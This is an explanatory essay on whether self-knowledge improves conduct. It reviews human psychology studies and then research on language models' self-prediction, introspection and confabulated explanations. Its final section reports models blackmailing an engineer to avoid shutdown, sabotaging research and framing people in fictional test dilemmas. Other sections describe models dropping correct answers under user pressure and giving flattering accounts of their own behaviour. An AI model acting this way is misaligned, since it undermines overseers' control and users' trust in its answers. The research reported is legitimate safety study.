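*Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior* (Falk, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns in a person's survey answers to estimate how precisely she knows herself, and reports that the estimate makes survey answers more informative. This method might not need an outside record and could be useful here, although someone who consistently flatters herself might still look precise.

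Conduct is also hard to measure. Sun (2025) argues that self-reports, acquaintances' reports and observed behaviour all have serious limits as measures of how good a person is overall. Leila may keep quiet about billing errors but spend every weekend looking after a sick neighbour, which makes her overall conduct hard to rate.

Even with perfect measures, this study would show only that self-knowledge and good conduct are correlated. To find out whether one causes the other, researchers would have to give accurate feedback to randomly chosen participants, check that they had learned from it, and compare their later behaviour with that of the other participants. No published study seems to have done all of this, but several have done part of it.

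### Predicting one's own generosity

Most people think they are more likely than their peers to act generously, and they can't all be right. Four studies in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) suggest that people overestimate their own generosity rather than underestimate other people's. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reviews these results and later ones.

| Situation | What people predicted for themselves | What people predicted for others | What people did |
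|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle when alone | About 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping to pick up the puzzle when in a group of three | About 90% | 50% | 23% |

The jigsaw study repeats the bystander experiments in a milder form. Students expected that being in a group would make other people 22 percentage points less likely to help, close to the real drop of 27, but thought it would make no difference to them. Similarly, when Epley and Dunning told people how others had behaved, they used the information to predict someone else's behaviour but were unwilling to use it to predict their own.

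In one of Dunning's voting studies, introspection also added little to what an observer could work out about who was more or less likely than average to vote, leaving aside any tendency for everybody to guess too high. People's predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, compared with 0.48 for predictions by strangers who had read five facts about each person's view of the election.

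These errors are large, and language models can also make flattering predictions about themselves. But the studies don't show that the errors made anyone less generous. At least four in ten of the students expected to buy a daffodil and didn't. A student who had foreseen that she wouldn't buy one might have made sure to bring money, or she might have decided that she wasn't the sort of person who buys charity daffodils and stopped feeling any pressure to. If Velleman is right that some people vote because they have said they would, the optimistic students may have behaved better than they would have with accurate predictions.

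A study of household budgets comes closer to showing that poor self-knowledge does harm. Researchers offered people a service that gave savings tips and tracked their spending. People thought it would do almost nothing for them, because they were determined to save, but they expected it to help others. Yet those randomly assigned to the service were about 11% more likely to meet their goals. Anyone who turned it down because she trusted her willpower would have lost something by not knowing herself. This is what the correction argument predicts, though for money rather than morals. But the service also helped people who hadn't realized they needed it.

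Dunning also describes a study at a summer school on Mallorca in which children said how many sweets they would give to other children and, a week later, had the chance to give some. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. The children who knew themselves better were not necessarily kinder, since a child who predicts two sweets and gives two is more accurate but less generous than one who predicts eight and gives four.

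### Students who cheated less than others forecast

People don't always overrate themselves. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, divided 67 University of Toronto students into three groups. One group did 15 tedious sums and could earn $5 by getting at least ten right. The experimenter told them that a software fault would show the answer if they pressed the space bar, and they believed nobody would know if they pressed it. A second group saw the same sums and said whether they would look at each answer. The third group did the sums with no chance to cheat.

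The students who could cheat did so on an average of 0.96 problems, while the forecasters expected to cheat on 4.82. A pilot study, in which forecasters made a single prediction for the whole test, found a difference of about the same size. In Teper, Tullett and colleagues' *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, forecasters again predicted more cheating than occurred.

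Teper and colleagues think the forecasters failed to imagine how they would feel. All the students wore sensors, which they thought were switched off. Measurements of heart activity, breathing and sweating suggested that students who could cheat were more worked up than those who only imagined it, and that those who were more worked up cheated less. Their explanation is plausible, but some of the arousal may have come from doing arithmetic, because students who had no chance to cheat sweated about as much as those who could. The sensors may also have made students wonder whether the experimenter was watching.

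According to a footnote in the paper, the difference in cheating remained significant after several students were excluded because their recordings had failed, but the reported F of 1.84 is not significant. This may be a misprint, since the original F was 10.43 and the analysis seems to have lost only two people. The pilot study, with over a hundred participants, is a better reason to believe the result.

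Because the forecasters and the students who took the test were different people, the experiment can't show whether any individual was wrong about herself, let alone whether the students who knew themselves best were the most honest. It does suggest that people can misjudge their future conduct and still act well. A student who would have predicted five lapses but had none knew herself poorly without harming anyone.

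Teper and colleagues don't think their result contradicts the daffodil study. They think people are bad at forecasting their emotions, which sometimes make them behave better and sometimes worse. The thought of cheating may make someone feel too guilty to do it, whereas a student who walks past a flower stall feels little. If so, people could overestimate or underestimate how well they will behave, depending on the situation, and telling them all to be more modest would make some of their forecasts less accurate.

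### What acquaintances can see

If people flatter themselves, those who know them may judge their character better than they do. Dunning cites studies in which others made better predictions, though of outcomes other than moral conduct. Roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last better than the student did, and colleagues' ratings predicted early promotion in the US Navy better than officers' own ratings did.

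Researchers disagree about how closely people's views of their own moral character match their acquaintances' views of them. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports moderately high agreement on honesty–humility and proneness to guilt between people who knew each other well. Helzer and colleagues also found agreement, both on specific traits and on character in general. But in *What is the moral person like?*, a study of 458 people, Pringle, Sun and Carlson found very little overlap between people's views of their own character and other people's views of them, according to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self view reputation and shared perceptions*. Differences in how well the acquaintances knew each other and in the questions asked may explain some of the disagreement.

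Even when people's ratings of themselves agree with other people's ratings of them, both can be wrong. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* combined data on 33,033 people and found that, on average, they rated their own personalities no more favourably than their acquaintances did. The ratings covered broad traits such as extraversion, and the result could mean either that people judge themselves fairly or that their acquaintances share their illusions.

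Self-ratings predict moral behaviour slightly. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* pooled data from 22 studies and found that people who described themselves as helpful gave more in the Dictator Game, in which one person decides how to split some money with another. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) reviewed 770 studies of how personality relates to behaviour in such games. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.26, and a trait with a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the differences in how people behave. Believing that one is morally better than the average person does not seem to predict fairness or trustworthiness in these games.

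*Seeing is Knowing* (Thielmann, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017) compares how well self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings predict prosocial and moral behaviour. This design can show which ratings are the better predictor. It doesn't by itself test whether people who know themselves better behave better, because that requires comparing people who differ in how accurately they judge themselves. Leila might know as well as her friends do that she keeps quiet about billing errors, and still keep the money.

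The most suggestive result in this area has the same problem. Pringle and colleagues found that people contributed more to a common fund in a group game when both they and their acquaintances saw them as moral. This shows that people whom everyone considers good, including themselves, tend to be good. It doesn't show that people who see themselves accurately behave better. A selfish man who admits that he is selfish, and whose friends agree, sees himself just as accurately, but he would score low on shared moral character. Based on this finding, we would expect him to keep his money.

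### Ethics professors and ethics classes

Some researchers have studied professional ethicists to see whether people who think hard about morality behave better. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments at American universities. They asked about behavior such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers. For example, they sent the professors e-mails that appeared to come from students and counted the replies.

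Ethicists did not behave clearly better than the other groups on any of these issues. About 60% of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists reported eating it at their last evening meal, not many fewer than the 45% of the other professors. Ethicists also did not consistently live closer to their own principles, since their behaviour matched their opinions better than other people's did on voting but worse on charity.

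Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They too found that ethicists mostly behaved no better. The exception was vegetarianism, where the ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat.

This counts against the idea that moral reflection reliably improves people, but it is weaker evidence about self-knowledge. An ethicist can study the duties of the rich for decades without examining why she behaves as she does. The comparison also can't show how studying ethics affects people, because those who choose the subject may already differ from those who don't.

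Trials of ethics teaching avoid that second problem. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 students at the University of California, Riverside, to a class on the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers then looked at receipts from campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students in the meat class and stayed at 52% in the charity class. A second study, published in 2021, found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, compared with students who did not take the class.

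One class about animals therefore seems to have changed what some students bought for lunch, at least for a few weeks. The students learned about farming and heard an argument, but didn't need to learn anything about themselves. The researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching had worked, but the result suggests that people can improve by focusing on the animals or people their choices affect, as Martin, the harsh teacher, needed to do with his students.

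### A coin and a mirror

In experiments published in 1997, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested attention to oneself more directly. Each participant had to assign one task to herself and the other to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. The experimenters told participants that most people thought flipping a coin was the fairest way to decide, and gave them a coin.

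In one of these experiments, ten of the twenty participants flipped the coin in private. Nine of the ten then gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who hadn't flipped it. If everyone who flipped had followed a fair coin, at least nine would have got the better task only about 1% of the time, so some of them probably ignored the result or found a reason to flip again. Participants who took the better task after flipping the coin nonetheless rated their choice as more moral than did those who took it without flipping. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, meaning the wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires.

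In a 1999 paper, Batson and colleagues placed a mirror in front of some participants. Among those who flipped the coin, 85% of participants without a mirror gave themselves the better task, compared with half of those with one, the share expected from honest flips. The usual explanation is that people who see themselves in a mirror compare their behavior with their own standards and then find it harder to fudge the result.

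The mirror seems to have worked by making people attend to what they were doing while they could still change it, though it gave them no insight into why they wanted the raffle tickets. This attention is close to the habit O'Hagan wants people to practise. But the groups were small, so the true effect could be much weaker, and behaving well in front of a mirror in a laboratory is very different from being honest over the long term.

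A retracted study gives a particular reason for caution about results of this kind. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that people lied less on forms if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom, supposedly because signing first made them think about their standards. In 2020, the same researchers reported that they could not repeat the result. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after other researchers found signs of fabricated data in one of its experiments. The case shows that a plausible result about moral self-awareness can be unreliable, though it doesn't discredit Batson's work.

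Reflection may also make people more likely to act on moral opinions that others don't share. Kurschilgen (2021) asked some participants to state their moral opinions before they made choices that could favour either equality or efficiency. Their choices became more polarised, in line with their differing ideas of what was fair. People who think hard about their values may act on them more faithfully, but whether this improves their conduct depends on the values. Huckleberry Finn believed he ought to report Jim, who had escaped from slavery, and would have behaved worse if he had been made to reflect on that belief as he paddled ashore to do so.

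### Telling people how they compare

Researchers can also try to give people more self-knowledge and see what happens. Hopwood, Stahlmann and colleagues (2023) did this for eating meat in *Personality, self-knowledge, and meat reduction intentions*. In the first of three studies, 1,013 American meat-eaters reported how much meat they ate and how much they gave to charity, among other things. They then guessed how they compared with a standard, such as the average American or official health advice, and learned the true answer.

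The researchers expected unwelcome news to make people want to change, but it mostly didn't. People who learned that they ate more meat than health authorities recommend wanted to eat less, but across the three studies, brief feedback had no meaningful effect on whether people intended to eat less meat. Those who scored below average on a questionnaire about moral character tended to be less interested in becoming more moral.

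Students in the Riverside classes, by contrast, changed what they bought after learning about the ethics of meat. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the feedback took a few minutes and the class took most of an hour, and nobody has compared them in the same study.

Feedback about honesty has done better. Hopwood and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Isabel Thielmann and Reinout de Vries, in which people became more motivated to improve after learning that they scored lower on honesty–humility, relative to others, than they had thought. Thielmann now leads a European project on whether self-knowledge makes people more moral. *Increasing Self-Knowledge to Promote Moral Behavior*, a CORDIS report on the project's work up to April 2025, describes a large experiment that compared personality feedback, guided introspection, both, and neither. Personality feedback did most to motivate people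 to set goals for moral change.

People may not act on their goals, however good their intentions, as the daffodil study suggests. The feedback is also a limited source of self-knowledge because the researchers based it on people's own questionnaire answers. They chose these because reports from acquaintances added little and were harder to collect. The feedback can correct someone's mistaken idea of how other people answer. But if Leila sincerely describes herself as scrupulous about money, her feedback will rate her as more scrupulous than most, even if she isn't.

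### Which way the influence runs

If future studies find that people with accurate views of themselves behave better, that finding would have at least three possible explanations. One is that self-knowledge helps people act well, as the correction argument holds.

Good conduct may also make it easier to be honest with oneself. Owen can look through his records without discomfort, while Leila has a reason not to open hers. *(Don't) tell me more about myself* (Burghart, Seidl and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on people who avoid feedback about themselves, and argues that avoiding it spares them discomfort but can keep them from knowing themselves. If people who have behaved badly avoid such feedback more, their ignorance is partly a result of their conduct. The low scorers in Hopwood's study, who were less interested in becoming more moral, may fit this pattern, although they may just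 have cared less about morality to begin with.

A third trait could also produce both accurate self-reports and good conduct. Someone who hates pretence will probably tell the truth on a questionnaire and on an expenses claim. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* reports an experiment in which people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Those who scored high on honesty–humility reported lower numbers. When they had a partner who trusted them, some seem to have rolled a six and reported a three or a four, apparently to be fair, since those numbers would have split the money evenly. So this trait doesn't always produce honest reports, and a researcher who counted every false report as bad conduct would misjudge these people.

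The present evidence can't distinguish between these three explanations, and all of them could be partly true. The budget study and the feedback on honesty give the first some support, and common sense makes the second hard to doubt.

Experts don't claim to know whether people who know themselves better behave better. In *A consensus statement on self-knowledge* (Thielmann, Back, Bleidorn and colleagues, 2026), 17 psychologists agreed, after a structured series of surveys, that self-knowledge is mostly specific to particular areas of life. A woman who judges her mathematical ability accurately, for example, may not know how she behaves when she is angry. They also agreed that the benefits of self-knowledge depend on the context, and that it is possible but difficult to improve. According to the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), the panel also stressed that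 evidence is lacking in some areas, and agreed that awareness of one's faults can be distressing. The Max Planck Institute's *KNOW-THYSELF*, the website of Thielmann's project, still lists the effect of self-knowledge on moral behaviour among the questions to answer.

CORDIS describes a new study in that project which tests whether greater self-knowledge makes people cooperate more in economic games. This would be much more direct evidence than anything above. But if feedback does make people cooperate more, the researchers will need to show that its accuracy was the cause. People who are told they are less honest than average may want to prove otherwise, whether or not it is true. The researchers could check this by giving some people overly harsh feedback and correcting it after the games. If those people cooperated just as much as people given accurate feedback, the unpleasantness of the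 feedback would explain the improvement better than self-knowledge would.

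## Whether language models know how they will behave

Researchers can test self-knowledge more thoroughly in a language model than in a person. They can put the same model through hundreds of situations, count what it does, and ask for its predictions in separate conversations, where it can't see what it did.

Suppose Ines runs a chain of pharmacies and wants a model to answer customers' questions about medicines. She asks it how often it would give up a correct answer because a customer insisted it was wrong, and it replies, "Almost never." She can check this prediction by running test conversations. But even a correct prediction may be based only on information about how rarely AI assistants in general do this. Nisbett and Wilson faced the same problem with people, and their test also applies to models. A model shows that it can introspect only if it predicts its own behavior better than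 an outsider does.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. They give the example of a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on her while she slept, and correctly says that she has a fever. Her report doesn't count as introspection because anyone could have read the thermometer.

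In one experiment, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

### Predictions about oneself and about AI in general

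In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a much larger test, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as discriminating, lying under pressure and misusing tools. They tested twelve models from six developers, counting three of the most advanced ones twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

They split each evaluation into conditions and measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each one. In the test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the conditions were academic subjects, and they counted how often a model dropped a correct answer when challenged. The models then predicted these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the conditions where its measured rates are higher, even if its predictions are all too high or too low.

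| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Predictions from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (their answers about themselves) |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | Not reported | 0.28 (one outside model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (their answers about themselves) |

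When the models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were nearly useless. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in on any subject. Seeing the exact test questions helped, but the models' answers about themselves were still no more accurate than their answers about "capable AI agents in general". The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

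A model also predicted its own behavior better when it saw its record, but an outside model that read the same record made more accurate predictions. If Ines has test results for her model, she has no reason to think it will interpret them better than another model would.

The 0.35 in the table is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, and averages tend to be more accurate as individual errors cancel out. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, by checking each model's predictions against every model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the predictions came from introspection, they should have matched the model's own behaviour much better than that of other models.

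When models all behave alike, a prediction about AI in general will be as accurate as a model's prediction about itself. In the test of ability, for instance, models mostly did worst on the same subjects. They differed far more in two tests of whether AI agents break the policies they are supposed to follow. In those tests, models' predictions about themselves scored higher than their predictions about AI in general (0.11 against −0.09 in one, 0.22 against 0.02 in the other). But other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behavior at least as well overall, scoring 0.24 and 0.21. These tests also involve long interactions, which are hard to predict from the opening.

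More advanced models did not clearly give more accurate self-reports. In the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, but the uncertainty is large enough that a modest improvement is still possible.

This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found, except that their participants seemed to draw on their culture's ideas about people, while Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models draw on what people have written about AI assistants. That needn't make a model behave badly. It could stand firm with every customer without knowing that it is firmer than other models, but Ines would have to test it to find this out.

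### Flattering predictions

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more favorable prediction. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they had seen the exact questions. In the test of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

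The students who expected to buy a daffodil for charity also thought better of themselves than of other people. Wanting to be generous may explain their mistake, but a model could make a similar one without any such wish. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model may have learned to deny that it would do harm whenever someone asks. In one evaluation of dangerous tool use, models denied almost everything when asked about themselves or any named model, but gave more varied answers about AI in general. Ines would therefore get a less flattering answer, and probably one at least as accurate, by asking how often AI assistants give in to customers.

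Making a flattering prediction about themselves may lead people to behave better, if saying they will vote, for example, makes them feel bound to turn up. Blandfort and Pawar collected predictions and measured behaviour separately, so their results don't show whether a model is less likely to do something when it has just written "I would not".

Models' answers to personality questionnaires are no better a guide to their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares these answers with people's ratings of how the models behaved, and reports an average correlation of 0.09. The human raters and an AI judge agreed fairly well about which models were guarded. But models that described themselves as more guarded were, if anything, rated slightly less guarded (a correlation of −0.14).

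### Training a model to predict itself

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that a model can know something about itself that outsiders can't easily learn. The researchers asked models about simple properties of an answer the models had not yet given, such as its second letter. At first the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on thousands of facts about its own responses.

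After training on facts about its own behaviour, Llama 70B predicted that behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour, though nobody had told it what that behaviour was.

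Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the tone of a film review they would write. It would also limit the ability's usefulness, since anyone who wants a model's answer can just ask the question.

The models had no such advantage on the kind of question Ines cares about. After training, Llama was right 74.5% of the time when predicting whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

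Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's score on questions about single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but when it had to describe its behaviour across a range of situations, the correlation rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They tentatively suggest that while a model processes a question, its network already contains information about its coming answer, so training only has to connect that information to a report, whereas the network does not at that moment represent how often the model would give in across a hundred different conversations. If they are right, this training teaches models very little of what the correction argument requires, because correcting a fault depends on knowing when one tends to commit it.

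Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models directly on records of one general tendency, how readily they agreed with things. All four became better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its behaviour before the training and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so it had partly learned to describe how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but by their own figures its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74).

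Training a model to describe itself may change its behaviour just because any further training alters the network that produces that behaviour, whereas if a woman changes after learning that she agrees too readily, it is probably because of what she has learned. A developer therefore has to measure the model's behaviour again after the training, and can't assume that any change is for the better. The gains also didn't carry over reliably to other kinds of behaviour.

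### Noticing a planted concept

Other researchers test whether a model can report what is happening inside it. As a model processes text, it produces patterns of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern that goes with a word such as "dust". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

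Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and position in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. On successful trials, it reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own reply.

Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not come through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own, which requires more than a tendency to say "dust". The experiment meets the first three conditions on successful trials, but Lindsey accepts that it supports the fourth only indirectly.

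The model failed much more often than it succeeded. After one injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and then mentioned how calm the ocean was. Lindsey warns that models may make up details when they describe what an injection feels like.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can tell what it meant to say. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it said it had intended the word. The model seems to check its earlier internal states to decide what it meant, so tampering with those states can make it claim a word it didn't choose.

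Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could have detected injections in Lindsey's experiment merely by registering that something was odd, without representing anything about its own states, because something was unusual only when there had been an injection. To test this, they added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these prompts as injections. They couldn't reliably tell the prompts from injections even when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer.

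Singh and colleagues also examined tests in which models predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did about as well, so these tests don't require introspection either.

They don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they couldn't test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations. A model that can notice something odd without identifying what it is could still help to detect tampering, but that ability wouldn't help it explain why it recommended one medicine over another.

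*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) gives a more favourable account by tracing how the open model Gemma3-27B detects an injected pattern. Some parts of its network respond to the pattern and suppress others that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Largely separate parts name the concept. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

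*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model normally denied injections even when signals inside its network reflected them. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Models may therefore notice more than they report, and their denials can reflect what they were trained to say about themselves.

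Even so, these tasks may be easier than they look. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. The classifier was right 37% of the time in a network with random weights, compared with 11% for guessing. In the fully pretrained network, the classifier was right 99% of the time, and the model itself was right 90% of the time in the most favourable setting. Because such a disturbance is easy to detect, a model that reports it may have no broader knowledge of its own workings. Noticing a planted concept is also very different from knowing that one is about to give in to an angry customer.

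### Preferences that models follow but can't describe

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) measured a model's choices and its self-reports separately as it learned. They invented preferences for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and a little about its price. They trained models to choose between two machines as he would, without stating his preferences. They then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how much weight each feature carried.

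Early in training, the weights implied by a large Qwen3 model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After three times as much training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

The smaller models' choices also came to match the intended preferences closely, with correlations of about 0.9, but their self-reports stayed inaccurate. In two of these models, the reported weights tended to be the opposite of those their choices implied.

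These models could follow preferences reliably without being able to state them. If the preferences had been about sparing people pain, the small models would have chosen about as kindly as the large one while giving a very inaccurate account of their values. This counts against the claim that reliable good behaviour requires knowing one's values. However, the test choices were much like those in training, and an accurate account might matter more in an unfamiliar situation, as it might have for Huckleberry Finn. The large model's choices improved a little as its reports became accurate, but both changes came with more training, so one may not have caused the other.

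A self-report can also be accurate by luck. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded only if it comes from the same process as the choice it describes. They built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter that chose equally well. They then measured how much each model relied on the same parts of its network to choose and to report. The overlap averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the two patterns of reliance overlap completely.

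Developers might one day use such a measure to check a self-report without observing the behaviour it describes. So far it has worked only for simple preferences that researchers deliberately trained into a model, and most of what developers want to ask about is more complicated. Whether a model will lie to protect a user's feelings, for example, may not depend on five features with fixed weights.

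### Explaining choices that were swapped or never made

Wu, who had secretly swapped people's choices between AI answers, also ran a version of this experiment on fifteen language models. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine of the models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33% of the time. In an earlier pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear after Wu told it that it had chosen that answer.

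The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first state only their choice, without reasons, four models accepted false choices significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the letter it had chosen was still in the conversation. Six models caught nearly every false choice with or without reasons. Some models seem to have relied on their earlier reasoning to notice a mismatch, while others may have checked their original answers.

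Knowing what they had chosen did little to make the models stand by it. In another version, Wu correctly told a model what it had chosen, said the other answer was much better and suggested it reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Changing one's mind isn't always a fault, and many of these comparisons had no clearly right answer. But a model that did this in one of Ines's pharmacies could know what it had said about a dose and still drop it as soon as a customer objected.

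In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. Every run was identical up to that question, so the network was in the same state each time and couldn't have been holding option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. The model had no earlier choice to remember and settled on an option only when it answered.

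The models could keep a secret choice if there was one. When Shkolnikov wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was option 8, the models named that option almost every time.

The models' explanations followed the same pattern. A model gave reasons for whichever option it had named. If Shkolnikov had supplied a choice and a reason beforehand, the model repeated that reason. P.S., the split-brain patient, explained his choice of a shovel just as fluently. But models may not invent every explanation. A model that writes out its reasoning first could choose an option while doing so, and would then have a real choice to report.

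The models had made no choice beforehand, but once they had named one in the conversation, they favoured it in about 99% of the continuations. Velleman's robot similarly goes to the library because it has said that it will.

Suppose a parent asks the pharmacy's model for a cough syrup, and it picks one of two similar brands more or less at random. When she asks why, it says that the one it picked is gentler on the stomach. If she then asks for a painkiller, the model may look for a gentle one, guided by the reason it invented for the syrup. Shkolnikov tested whether models keep to a choice, which doesn't show whether they would also keep to a reason. Even if they do, the next customer will normally start a new conversation, in which the model has no record of that reason.

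## Whether explaining values first makes language models act better

Suppose a customer tells the model in one of Ines's pharmacies that her elderly father keeps waking her at night, and asks how much sedative she can put in his tea without him noticing. The model refuses. It explains that the drug could hurt him and that he should decide for himself what he takes.

The model's developer could train the next version on this explanation. If the model writes its reasons before it answers, those reasons may also guide the answer. And Ines could read them to decide whether to trust the model with other customers.

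Each of these uses requires a different kind of accuracy. Training material has to give good reasons, but those reasons needn't be what produced this refusal. Reasoning that guides an answer has to get the situation right, and the answer has to depend on that reasoning. Ines needs the explanation to identify what produced the answer. If the model refused only because the word "sedative" appeared, what it said about the father will mislead her about what it will do when a customer asks about another drug.

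### Training on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its own models.

Most of the relevant experiments used Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested it in scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do such things in very similar scenarios, but misconduct fell only to 15%.

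Next, they changed how they produced the examples. They gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty, then deleted these instructions before training. The AI resisted temptation in both the old and new examples, but in the new ones it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. The best version of this training cut misconduct to about 3%.

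The researchers also tried examples in which the user faces the dilemma. For example, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm, and the AI gives careful advice. A small amount of this material worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples. The table lists amounts in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

| Training material | Tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
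|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists temptation and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice also gave the best results of these sets in a broader automated check of the model's conduct. The broader check matters because training on scenarios like the test can improve the test result without improving much else. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

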